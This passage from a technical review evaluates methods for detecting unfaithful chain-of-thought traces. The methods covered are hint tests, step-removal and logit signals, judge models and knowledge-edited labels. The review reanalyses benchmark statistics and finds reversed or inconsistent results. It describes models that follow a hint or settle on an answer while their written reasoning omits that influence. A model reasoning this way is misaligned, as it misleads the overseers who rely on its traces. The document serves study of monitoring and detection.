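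Jia and colleagues tested the measures on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models classified 89.4% of Qwen's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek's as acknowledging the hint's influence. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. KL-Nec separated the models clearly but in the wrong direction, since blocking the trace had less effect on Qwen. In a model trained to repair code, KL-DE varied with how certain the model was of its answer, so it did not cleanly measure the shortcut.

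This test provides little evidence about single traces. It compares two models on one kind of question and doesn't check whether the measures identify which traces hid the hint.

Their training experiments give somewhat broader support. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a professor's hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. When they changed the training to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer, the traces mentioned the hint much more often, and the entropy and gradient measures also improved. Some of these changes act on gradients during training, so it is less surprising that the gradient measures improved.

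The completeness measures could also miss a hint that the trace omits. The model attended to the whole prompt when it processed the trace, so its internal activations for the trace tokens can carry the hint even when the words don't mention it. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt doesn't stop the hint from reaching the answer through those activations. KL-DE could therefore be close to zero for a trace that never mentions the professor.

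### The step-removal score points the wrong way

Another measure of dependence, like KL-Nec, has given the opposite of the expected result. Angdembay and colleagues compared the step-removal score with the human labels on 633 FINE-CoT traces from Llama and Qwen, treating a low score as a sign of unfaithfulness, as intended. They then repeated the test on their hint-induced traces.

| Traces | AUROC, used as intended | 95% interval |
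|---|---|---|
| All human-labelled | 0.349 | 0.305 to 0.389 |
| Human-labelled, right answers | 0.333 | 0.264 to 0.408 |
| Human-labelled, wrong answers | 0.470 | 0.402 to 0.538 |
| Hint-induced and genuine, Llama | 0.389 | 0.301 to 0.481 |
| Hint-induced and genuine, Qwen | 0.251 | 0.166 to 0.350 |

Only the result for wrong answers is consistent with guessing. In the other results, unfaithful traces tend to score as *more* faithful than faithful ones. The average score was 0.230 for faithful traces with right answers and between 0.371 and 0.405 for the other three groups. The reversal remained almost as strong after Angdembay and colleagues controlled for trace length. Prefix instability was also reversed, with an AUROC of 0.374. Neither effect is universal. On the biomedical questions, with only 40 traces per model, the step-removal score was close to chance.

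Their proposed explanation is that the score measures how tightly the answer is tied to the text. A model that can really solve the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its score is low. A model that couldn't have found the answer by itself depends on the text it wrote to support it, so deletions hurt. The next table shows this for two new models with the same jacket trace, again with invented numbers:

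| Deleted step | Solver: probability of B | Change | Dependent rationaliser: probability of B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | | 0.97 | |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| **Mean** | | **0.04** | | **0.38** |

The intended reading makes the solver look unfaithful and the rationaliser look faithful.

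This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover every kind of rationalisation. The second jacket model gave B a high probability before it wrote anything, so deletions would barely affect it, and its low score would correctly count against it. A faithful model that needs its written steps would also be scored correctly, with a high score. But faithful models that can solve the problem without their written steps get low scores too, and rationalising models that depend on theirs get high ones. Whether higher scores indicate faithfulness on a given dataset depends on which of these four cases are most common. FINE-CoT has many faithful traces with right answers, which may be why faithful models that don't need their steps dominate there.

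The hint-induced traces support the explanation less than their low AUROCs suggest. As with the probes, the label is confounded with difficulty, because only the genuine traces came from questions the model had solved without help. Angdembay and colleagues also appear to have computed the score without the hint in the prompt, so the model had only the question and its own text. This setup makes the comparison close to one between solvers and dependent rationalisers. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the result as a replication of the mechanism rather than fully independent evidence that the score is inversely related to faithfulness.

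Reversing the score, so that a high value counts as unfaithful, is risky. It would give an AUROC of 0.651 on the human-labelled traces, but Angdembay and colleagues chose that direction after seeing the data. On wrong answers the reversed score reaches only 0.530, which is within the margin of error of chance. It could also fail badly on harder questions, where even a model that reasons faithfully needs every step it writes.

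## Asking a judge model to read the trace

A tester can give a second language model, the judge, the question, the trace and instructions, and get back a verdict, usually with one query per trace. Trace edits, hint tests and probability readings require access to the model that wrote the trace, but a judge needs only the text, so a tester can use one on traces from closed models or models that no longer run.

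### What the judge sees and returns

Shen and colleagues prompt their whole-trace judge to act as a "Faithfulness Auditor" and give it much the same instructions as their human annotators had. Like the annotators, the judge labels each trace unfaithful, faithful or uncertain.

The prompt gives the judge the question and the trace but not the correct answer. This makes sense because unfaithful traces are more common among wrong answers, so a judge that knew which answers were wrong could beat chance just by flagging those. Withholding the answer doesn't fully solve this, since a strong judge can often work it out. A tester can check whether the judge is relying on correctness by scoring it separately on traces with right and wrong answers.

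The tester should give the judge the model's whole prompt, though, not only the question. If they leave out the user's "I think it's B", the judge can't detect that the jacket trace never mentions it.

The judge must code a trace as "uncertain" whenever it can't confidently identify unfaithful behaviour, so a judge that applied this rule literally would have to give that code even to a faithful trace.

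F1 and kappa need two classes, so the tester also has to decide which class to put the uncertain traces in. Suppose 30 of 100 traces are unfaithful. The judge flags 24 traces, 18 of them correctly, and is uncertain about 20 more, of which 8 are unfaithful.

| Treatment of the 20 uncertain traces | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as faithful | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Count them as unfaithful | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
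| Leave them out | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Leaving them out looks best only because it removes the hard cases. Shen and colleagues don't state which rule they used. Having the judge return a number from 0 to 100 avoids the problem, but the tester then has to choose a cut-off.

### Checking steps or judging the whole trace

Shen and colleagues compared two kinds of judge. Step-Judge checks whether each step is logically sound. Faithful-Judge, which they credit to Arcuschin and colleagues, reads the whole trace and decides whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

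A step checker's output is more useful to a reader because it points to a particular line. But a trace can accurately record a mistake the model made, so an error in a line doesn't show that the trace is unfaithful. The next table applies a short rubric to the jacket question. The first two columns are the identical traces ending at 66, and the third is the trace from a model that actually taxed the full price and got 68.

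| | 66, computed while writing | 66, settled on beforehand | 68, honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Yes | Yes | No, the tax is on 80 instead of 60 |
| Are the necessary steps there? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a conclusion change without explanation? | No | No | No |
| **Step checker's verdict** | Faithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| **Whole-trace judge's verdict** | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
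| **Truth** | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |

The step checker wrongly passes the rationalisation, whose arithmetic is fine, and wrongly flags the honest mistake. A whole-trace judge that follows its instructions doesn't flag the honest mistake, which is how Shen and colleagues explain its generally better scores. But it can't single out the rationalisation, because the first two columns contain the same text, and a better rubric or a more capable judge wouldn't change this. If a judge did give those two traces different verdicts, the difference would come from randomness in its sampling.

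The two kinds of judge overlap in practice. Shen and colleagues' whole-trace prompt lists logical inconsistencies and abrupt jumps as signs of unfaithfulness, so a judge using it still has to check how the steps connect.

### Finding planted errors

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measured how well judges do that checking. It used 450 solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition maths problems in which people had labelled every step. In the 450 selected, the labellers had marked every step correct and useful. The median length was 13 steps.

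A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed, while the other steps stayed the same. In one case, "add 19x" became "subtract 19x".

Three judge models, all released in 2025, each did two tasks. In the first, they read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, they read the whole solution and named the first faulty step, or said there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

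| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging one step** | | | |
| Planted errors caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Difference (points) | 71.3 | 65.1 | 81.6 |
| **Judging the whole solution** | | | |
| Altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Difference (points) | 34.4 | 39.1 | 53.8 |
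| Faulty step named exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted errors in the first task, so it would have ranked first if the judges had been tested only on flawed traces. But it also flagged nearly three in ten sound steps. When the score includes false alarms, it ranks last and o4-mini ranks first.

The judges were much worse at finding the faulty step than at noticing that something was wrong, naming the exact step 26 to 33 percentage points less often than they flagged the solution. Between 76% and 81% of their guesses were within two steps of the error, and on average they guessed too early.

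The false alarms on whole solutions are the more serious problem for anyone judging a single trace. If a third of the solutions contained an error, only about 54% of o4-mini's flags would be correct at these rates. Length contributes to the false alarms, because a judge that wrongly objected to 5% of sound steps would flag about half of all sound 13-step solutions (1 - 0.95¹³). Reasoning models now write much longer traces.

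The prompts may be part of the cause. As printed, the prompts for both tasks include the solution steps but not the maths problem, so a sound step that uses a number from the problem could look unsupported.

The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained far more mathematical notation than the ones it missed. When it missed one, its explanation often included the phrase "directly follows". Judge models may therefore do worse on traces about law or medicine, which contain little notation, but Mittal and Arike tested only maths.

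They also suggest that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%, because the judges tend to miss different errors. But if the tester flagged every step that any one judge flagged, the tester would wrongly flag at least 30% of sound steps, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many. The figure would be about 44% if the three judges' false alarms were independent.

### Noticing missing steps

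For a third task, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from each solution. The judges rated the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 (no reasoning) to 3 (most of the relevant steps) to 4 (all of it). GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores and was also given the original solution and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
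|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Every judge scored solutions too highly at every level. With 70% of the middle steps removed, more than half of each judge's ratings were still 3 or 4. The judges also ranked solutions poorly by completeness, and their correlation with the reference scores never rose above 0.33. Mittal and Arike think judges treat smoothly written text as complete.

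Skipped steps are the most common sign of unfaithfulness in FINE-CoT, so this weakness affects what a judge most often needs to notice. The size of the gap is uncertain because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, not from people. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, but that doesn't seem to have helped it, since o4-mini stayed closer to the reference at every level.

C2-Faith tests whether judges can find flaws in the written reasoning. Mittal and Arike state that their version of faithfulness concerns the structure of the reasoning, not the model's internal computation, so a judge with a perfect score on all three tasks would still pass the second jacket model's trace. They also used a single fixed prompt for each task, and newer judges may well do better.

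### Comparing instead of rating

Judges can also be too generous because they tend to approve of text they wrote themselves. This matters when a tester uses the same model to write and judge a trace. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to remove this bias by having the judge compare two continuations instead of rating one. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the trace after one of its steps and keep the first part.
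2. Have the model write a new continuation with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction.
3. Show the judge the original and the flawed continuation, and ask which follows better from the first part.
4. Repeat for every cut and every type of flaw.

The score *F* is the share of comparisons that the original wins. Both continuations come from the same model and share the same opening, so a bias toward that model's style shouldn't favour either. Sun and colleagues then multiply *F* by *C*, the judge's average confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer, counting any "no" as zero.

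For the jacket, a tester might cut the trace after step 2 and have the model continue with "10% of 80 is 8" and reach 68. A sensible judge would prefer the original. Three possible cuts and five types of flaw give 15 comparisons. If the original wins 14 of them and *C* is 0.95, the final score is 14/15 × 0.95, or about 0.89.

Sun and colleagues mostly tested the method by having it choose the best of several solutions to each question. With GPT-4o-mini on competition maths, the chosen solutions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 78.7% for ordinary chains of thought and 83.3% for the best rival method. On easier school maths, the same model did slightly worse with the full method (91.8%) than without it (92.4%). The full method came first or second in eight of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

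Using the chosen solutions as worked examples in prompts raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on commonsense questions from 49.6% to 63.4%, though most of the other gains were small.

These results suggest that the comparisons help pick out good solutions. They don't show that the score detects unfaithful traces, because Sun and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers and defined faithfulness as sound links between correct steps. In one of their examples, a model was asked for the value of 1 raised to an enormous power. Its trace included an irrelevant remark that any number to the power of 0 is 1, and reached the right answer for the right reason. The trace scored only 0.596 because of the remark, but if the remark was part of the model's reasoning, including it was faithful.

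The score is also relative, so the original continuation can contain a mistake and still win every comparison if the planted flaws are worse. The method also loses much of a judge's advantage in compute, since a 13-step trace with five types of flaw needs 60 new continuations and 60 comparisons. Sun and colleagues offer a lighter version that samples only three cuts. It needs 15 of each and often performed as well.

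### Tasks on which readers did no better than chance

C2-Faith and FACT-E concern flaws that a careful reader could find in the text. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (ICML 2026) covers questions whose answers come from experiments on the model. On many of its nine tasks, both human reviewers and leading models with optimised prompts did no better than chance.

Most of the tasks aren't about faithfulness. In an earlier account of the project, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe one where the judge reads part of a trace and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. They get the true answer by running the model 50 times from that point. In another, the judge reads a trace and predicts whether it will make the model report more or less confidence afterwards.

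Two tasks come close to the hint test. In one, a user gives an opinion about a moral dilemma, and the judge must decide from a single trace whether the model agreed because of that opinion. In the other, the hint is that a Stanford professor favours an answer. That answer is always correct, so the judge can't succeed by spotting wrong answers. Ivanova and colleagues ran each question 50 times with the opinion or hint and 50 times without. They labelled a trace as influenced if it gave the suggested answer and the suggestion had clearly shifted the model's answers to that question.

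Each method's score is the share of influenced traces it flagged multiplied by the share of uninfluenced traces it did not flag. Flagging by coin flip scores 0.25, and flagging every trace scores 0. The score is also adjusted for cases in which the model would have given the suggested answer anyway.

On the professor task, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 without labelled examples. On a new set of questions about everyday physical reasoning, its score fell to 0.46, which is still above chance. On the opinion task, GPT-5.2 with a few labelled examples scored 0.825 on moral dilemmas, but the judges fell to about chance on questions about whether online comments were sarcastic. Part of that drop came from using cut-offs that suited the dilemmas but not the sarcasm questions.

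In the opinion task, the influenced traces tended to come from questions on which the model was unsure. This is a confounder, because a judge could do well by looking for hesitation without detecting the user's influence. A method that measured only the model's indecision reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm questions.

A judge can fail even when the text contains the information it needs. On the task about when the model would stop, GPT-5.2 had to answer yes or no, and it answered "yes" for at least 97% of the partial traces, although "yes" was correct for only half. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled examples did much better from the same text. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that no single method was best on every task, but a combination of all of them beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

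Ivanova and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 did poorly with unfamiliar material, so their project can't show how often reading a trace fails in general. It does weaken the case for treating human labels such as FINE-CoT's as ground truth.

### What the text can settle

A judge can identify faults that are visible in the text, such as a contradiction within the trace, a missing step that the conclusion needs, or a statement that the model saw no hint when the prompt plainly contains one. It can also report whether the trace mentions a hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason. A tester can check each finding by having the judge quote the passage and then reading it.

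Calling a trace unfaithful because it contains contradictions or omits steps requires a further assumption, since faithful traces can do both. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better suited to flagging unreliable outputs than to certifying sound ones. That seems right, but flagging an output as unreliable doesn't show that its trace is unfaithful.

A judge finding no fault is less informative than one finding a fault, because it can't tell from the trace when the model settled on its answer, whether a written step had any effect, or what else influenced the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult medical diagnosis task that the model needed its written reasoning to solve. The patient's sex strongly affected the diagnoses, but the traces almost never mentioned this influence. A judge reading one of those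 traces would have nothing to object to, but changing the patient's sex in the prompt and rerunning the model many times would reveal the effect.

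## How the methods rank on the same traces, and why rankings disagree

Judge models scored highest when Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors on FINE-CoT. The eleven were two baselines (random guessing and perplexity), five counterfactual tests, two logit signals and two judges. Perplexity and the logit signals have scores only for traces from the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the table averages the published scores over those two. All figures are multiplied by 100.

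| Family | Detector | F1, all four question sets | F1, LogiQA and AQuA | Kappa, LogiQA and AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random guessing | 40 | 38 | -10 |
| | Perplexity | 37 | 35 | -5 |
| Counterfactual | Adding mistakes | 52 | 53 | 25 |
| | Early answering | 45 | 43 | 4 |
| | Paraphrasing | 39 | 35 | 10 |
| | Option shuffling | 38 | 37 | 3 |
| | Removing steps | 37 | 35 | 6 |
| Logit | Answer tracing | 47 | 38 | -13 |
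| | Information gain | 38 | 38 | 5 |
| Judge | Step-Judge (checks each step) | 64 | 63 | 33 |
| | Faithful-Judge (reads the whole trace) | 72 | 71 | 55 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that judges consistently outperform the alternatives and that logit signals perform worst. Their full results mostly support the conclusion about judges. The whole-trace judge has the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations of four question sets and four models, and the step checker narrowly beats it in two of the other three. They also put the judges' typical F1 at 65 to 77, but even the whole-trace judge scored below 65 in half of the combinations.

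In the remaining exception, traces from Gemini on the biomedical question set HLE-Bio, removing steps scored 66.7 and the whole-trace judge scored 42.5. All five counterfactual tests beat the judge there. But their accuracies here (28.6, 42.9, 50.0, 57.1 and 71.4%) are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the tests may have covered as few as 14 traces. With so few, one or two different verdicts could change the ranking.

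The evidence that logit signals are worst is weaker. On the open models, the two logit signals average an F1 of 42.2 and the five counterfactual tests average 42.3, so the families are tied. Kappa separates them, but only because of answer tracing, whose kappa is below zero in seven of eight combinations. Information gain has an average kappa of 2.7 over the same eight, slightly better than removing steps (0.2) or option shuffling (0.1), though none of these three is much use.

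Even answer tracing's negative kappa is hard to interpret, because random guessing did just as badly. Random guesses should be right about half the time and have a kappa near zero. In all eight open-model combinations, they were right less than half the time, and their kappa averaged -13, compared with -10 for answer tracing. The cause could be bad luck, especially if the same sequence of guesses was reused for several models, or a fault in the scoring.

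### What F1 rewards

The choice between F1 and kappa matters because a detector that flags every trace can get a good F1, and how good depends on the base rate *p*. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

At a base rate of 30%, this gives 0.60/1.30, or 0.46. It gives 0.67 at 50% and 0.83 at 71%. An F1 below the value for its base rate is not a good result, and the base rate in FINE-CoT varies a lot between question sets and models.

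Shen and colleagues report accuracy, F1 and kappa for each combination, but not the underlying counts. For small datasets, there is often only one plausible set of counts that matches all three figures. The next table shows counts reconstructed this way for four results.

| Traces from | Detector | Traces | Unfaithful | Flagged | Flagged correctly | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HLE-Bio | Answer tracing | 28 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 76.2 | 5.4 |
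| Llama, HLE-Bio | Information gain | 40 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, LogiQA | Answer tracing | 96 | 32 | 81 | 21 | 37.2 | -20.3 |
| Qwen, LogiQA | Whole-trace judge | 96 | 32 | 33 | 21 | 64.6 | 46.5 |

The highest F1 any logit signal achieved is the 76.2 in the first row. Flagging every trace as unfaithful would have scored 83.3, because 20 of the 28 traces are unfaithful. The whole-trace judge's 79.2 is also below that baseline, if it was scored on the same 28 traces.

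Shen and colleagues cite information gain's F1 of 9.5 in the second row as a sign of how hard biomedical traces are to judge. But the two detectors' kappas, 5.4 and 5.0, are almost the same, and both mean agreement barely above chance. The F1 scores are 67 points apart mainly because answer tracing flagged most traces and information gain flagged only one. The detectors also don't seem to have been tested on the same set of traces, since an accuracy of 52.5% is impossible with 28 traces.

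In the LogiQA rows, by contrast, the gap between detectors is real. Answer tracing and the judge each caught 21 of the 32 unfaithful traces, but answer tracing raised 60 false alarms and the judge raised 12.

Answer tracing probably flags so many traces because its rule is strict. According to the benchmark's appendix, the method checks whether the answer's logit "monotonically increases", meaning that it never falls from one step to the next. Over seven or eight steps, the logit will often dip slightly at least once, even if it clearly rises overall. If one dip was enough for a flag, the poor result may be due more to this rule than to the signal. The first jacket model would then have been flagged because the probability of B fell from 0.34 to 0.33 at step 2, even though it later rose to 0.97.

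### Scores that cannot belong together

Some of the published results fit no set of counts at all. For the whole-trace judge on AQuA, with traces from GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark reports an accuracy of 63.0, an F1 of 54.5 and a kappa of 46.0. Out of 100 traces, that accuracy means 37 errors. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + errors),

where *TP* is the number of correct flags, so *TP* must be about 22. The remaining 41 correct verdicts are then faithful traces that the judge passed.

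The only remaining unknown is how the 37 errors divide into false alarms and missed traces. Kappa is highest when they are all of one kind. If all 37 are false alarms, 22 traces are unfaithful and the judge flags 59. Agreement expected by chance is then 0.22 × 0.59 + 0.78 × 0.41, or 0.45, and kappa is (0.63 - 0.45) / (1 - 0.45), or about 0.33. No split of the errors can therefore produce the reported kappa of 46.0 (0.46).

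The judge's other three results on AQuA have the same fault. The reported kappa is 63.2 for Llama, 66.5 for Qwen and 44.7 for Gemini, but the accuracy and F1 allow at most about 57, 58 and 31. Someone may have left out traces with an "uncertain" verdict for one measure and kept them for another, or made a copying mistake.

If the judge's accuracy and F1 are right but its kappa is wrong, the judge ranks fourth at best on the GPT-4o-mini traces, behind three trace edits with reported kappas above 33: adding mistakes (42.1), removing steps (40.8) and paraphrasing (35.6).

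The judge's best LogiQA result has a different problem, which is that its reported accuracy and F1 appear inconsistent. For Llama, the benchmark reports an accuracy of 73.6% and an F1 of 77.7%. The other detectors' results for Llama on LogiQA imply that 33 of the 87 traces were unfaithful. An accuracy of 73.6% means 23 errors, so even a judge that caught all 33 unfaithful traces would have an F1 of 66/(66 + 23), or 74.2%.

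The published F1 of 77.7 fits almost exactly if whoever computed it treated *faithful* as the class to detect. That would be an easy mistake to make, because the judge's prompt codes faithful traces as 1, while the benchmark's formal definition codes unfaithful ones as 1. On the unfaithful class, the F1 would be about 68, still the highest in its combination, ahead of the step checker's 59.4.

So the judges' lead on this benchmark looks genuine, but its size is less certain than the tables suggest.

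### A second ranking with a different order

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested several of the same methods on the same four question sets, as baselines for VERITAS, their detector that reads a model's internal activations. They computed the scores once with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and once with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their results averaged over the four sets. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

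| Detector | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3 | Balanced accuracy, Llama | AUROC, Qwen3 | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tracing | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.698 | 0.651 |
| Early answering | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.657 | 0.591 |
| Information gain | 0.574 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| Judge model | 0.574 | 0.521 | none | none |
| Perplexity | 0.542 | 0.512 | 0.547 | 0.519 |

Answer tracing now ranks first, though it was the weakest detector in FaithCoT-Bench by kappa, and the judge ranks close to the bottom. The judge still beats the other four detectors only on AQuA with Qwen3, where it scores 0.673 and the best of the others scores 0.668.

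For at least one combination of model and dataset, the change of measure does not explain why the ranking reverses. In the counts reconstructed from FaithCoT-Bench for Qwen's LogiQA traces, the judge caught 21 of 32 unfaithful traces and passed 52 of 64 faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Answer tracing also caught 21 but passed only 4 of the 64, for 0.36. On the same measure, Wang and colleagues report 0.606 for the judge and 0.709 for answer tracing on LogiQA with Qwen3, so something else must differ.

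Shen and colleagues describe their judge as a stronger language model that evaluates other models' traces. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as judges, the two small models that wrote many of the traces. They switched reasoning mode off and collected one verdict per trace. They credit the judge baseline to Mittal and Arike, whose judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

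A fifth test set in the same paper suggests that these small judges read poorly. BonaFide contains 1,016 traces by ten models, all of which followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. A trace counts as faithful if it admits relying on the hint. Wang and colleagues asked the judge exactly that, whether the trace discloses that the hint influenced the answer, and a competent reader should usually be able to tell. Their judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.581 and 0.425, the second of which is worse than guessing. (Information gain did best of the five simple methods on this set, with 0.742 and 0.767, so the order changed yet again.)

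The FaithCoT-Bench judge's prompt contains much the same instructions as the annotators received, which helps the judge predict their labels. The later prompt is only a few sentences long. With it, the judge decides whether the reasoning forms "a coherent path that genuinely supports the answer" and can give only two verdicts.

FaithCoT-Bench computes logit signals only for traces by the two open models. Wang and colleagues used traces by all four models and replayed them through Qwen3 or Llama. Qwen3 wrote none of these traces. If they computed answer tracing on the replayed text, as the layout of their results implies, the Qwen3 score describes how Qwen3's confidence changes as it reads another model's reasoning and gives no information about how the model that wrote the trace reached its answer.

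And yet answer tracing did better with Qwen3 than with Llama, which had at least written some of the traces. One explanation is that Qwen3 often knows the right answer and stays doubtful when a trace argues for a wrong one. Since wrong answers come with unfaithful traces more often, such doubt would predict the labels fairly well. Angdembay and colleagues found that simply knowing whether the answer was wrong gives an AUROC of 0.696, practically the same as answer tracing's 0.698 here. (The two figures come from somewhat different sets of traces, so the match may be a coincidence.)

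To turn a score into a verdict, a tester must decide whether high or low values are suspicious and where to set the threshold. Wang and colleagues state a threshold of 0.5, which makes sense for a probability but not for information gain or perplexity, because those are on other scales. They don't explain how they converted those scores or which direction they treated as unfaithful.

They did train their other classifiers on part of the labelled data. If they also fitted the simple signals this way, the fitting would have chosen whichever direction worked. For answer tracing on Qwen's LogiQA traces, swapping every verdict would raise balanced accuracy from 0.36 to 0.64. Angdembay and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the step-removal score. A detector that does well only after its direction is learned from labels is still useful, but it differs from one that follows a rule fixed beforehand.

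The sets used by Wang and colleagues contain 1,304 traces, of which 382 (29%) are unfaithful. These figures match the yes-or-no labels in the public release, not the labels in the original paper. The two comparisons therefore used slightly different labels, though the difference is probably too small to reverse a ranking by itself.

The judge's lower ranking seems most likely to come from the use of a weak judge, and answer tracing's higher ranking from a fitted direction or a check on correctness. Researchers could settle much of this with little effort by running one strong judge with both prompts on the released traces and scoring answer tracing under a rule written down in advance. Until then, the result that a judge beats the other methods on FINE-CoT is somewhat better supported, because Angdembay and colleagues found the same with their own judge prompt.

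### Labels from edited knowledge

Every ranking so far except the BonaFide scores depends on people's reading of the traces. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to avoid this by changing the facts a model has learned. They start with a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and make two versions of one model, one in which the capital of France is Berlin and one in which it is London. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the Berlin version and unfaithful for the London version.

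To test a method, they apply it to one version of the model with both explanations and check which gets the higher faithfulness score. They call the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation wins the method's diagnosticity:

*D* = (number of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores strictly higher) / (number of pairs).

This resembles AUROC, except that each faithful explanation competes only with its own partner and a tie counts as a loss.

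Four tasks use this principle: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects that belong to a category, and answering questions that need several facts. In the counting task, the edited model might treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. Given a countertop, a grape and a kiwi, it would still count two fruits, but they would be the countertop and the kiwi instead of the grape and the kiwi. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiments, "editing" meant putting the new facts in the prompt and telling the model to use them. Templates or another language model supplied the explanations.

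Zaman and Srivastava tested seven methods. Three are trace edits: early answering, adding mistakes and paraphrasing. A fourth, filler tokens, replaces the explanation with dots. CC-SHAP compares the question words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The last two, counterfactual edits and simulatability, were designed for explanations written after the answer. Counterfactual edits insert a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer.

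The table gives diagnosticity for the five methods that apply to chains of thought.

| Method | Fact checking, Qwen | Fact checking, Gemma | Average, four tasks and both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.561 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.554 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.508 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.487 |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.460 |

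Guessing would score 0.5, so on average none of these methods can reliably tell which of two explanations is faithful. Paraphrasing was the most consistent method. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, significantly so in five, but never above 0.609. No method did significantly better than chance on questions that need several facts.

The two high scores for Qwen on fact checking, 0.824 for filler tokens and 0.752 for early answering, did not recur in other tests. With Gemma, both methods scored below 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the scores were 0.459 and 0.484, and when the model wrote its own explanations, they were 0.475 and 0.504. Filler tokens scored 0.299 on the instruction-tuned version of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting an explanation short can leave a fragment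 unlike any of the model's usual input, so that the model's response has little to do with faithfulness.

They report correlations of at least 0.9 between the scores from the two ways of editing and conclude that the choice makes little difference. But counterfactual edits and simulatability score close to zero under both, which is enough by itself to produce a high correlation. On fact checking, filler tokens ranked first among the five methods in the table when the edits were made in the prompt, and last when they were made to the weights.

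Counterfactual edits scored 0.000 in all eight combinations, almost certainly because of ties and not because the method always ranks the wrong explanation higher. A method that outputs only yes or no usually gives both explanations the same verdict, and a tie counts as a loss. Two random yes-or-no verdicts would favour the faithful explanation only a quarter of the time, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for such methods.

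The same rule inflates another finding. Zaman and Srivastava compared yes-or-no versions of the trace edits with versions that measure how far the answer's probability moves, and the probability versions scored higher every time. For early answering on fact checking, the yes-or-no version scored 0.030 and the probability version scored 0.752. Most of that gap probably comes from breaking ties. Measuring the size of the change may still help, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

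Labels made by editing can be wrong because the edit may fail. For example, a model told that the capital of France is London may still rely on the correct answer, which it has seen thousands of times in training. Zaman and Srivastava checked for this by comparing perplexities, assuming that a model should assign lower perplexity to the faithful explanation. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The highest score in the main results, CC-SHAP's 0.939 with Gemma, comes from the analogy task, where the labels are the least trustworthy. With Qwen, CC-SHAP scored 0.318 on the same task.

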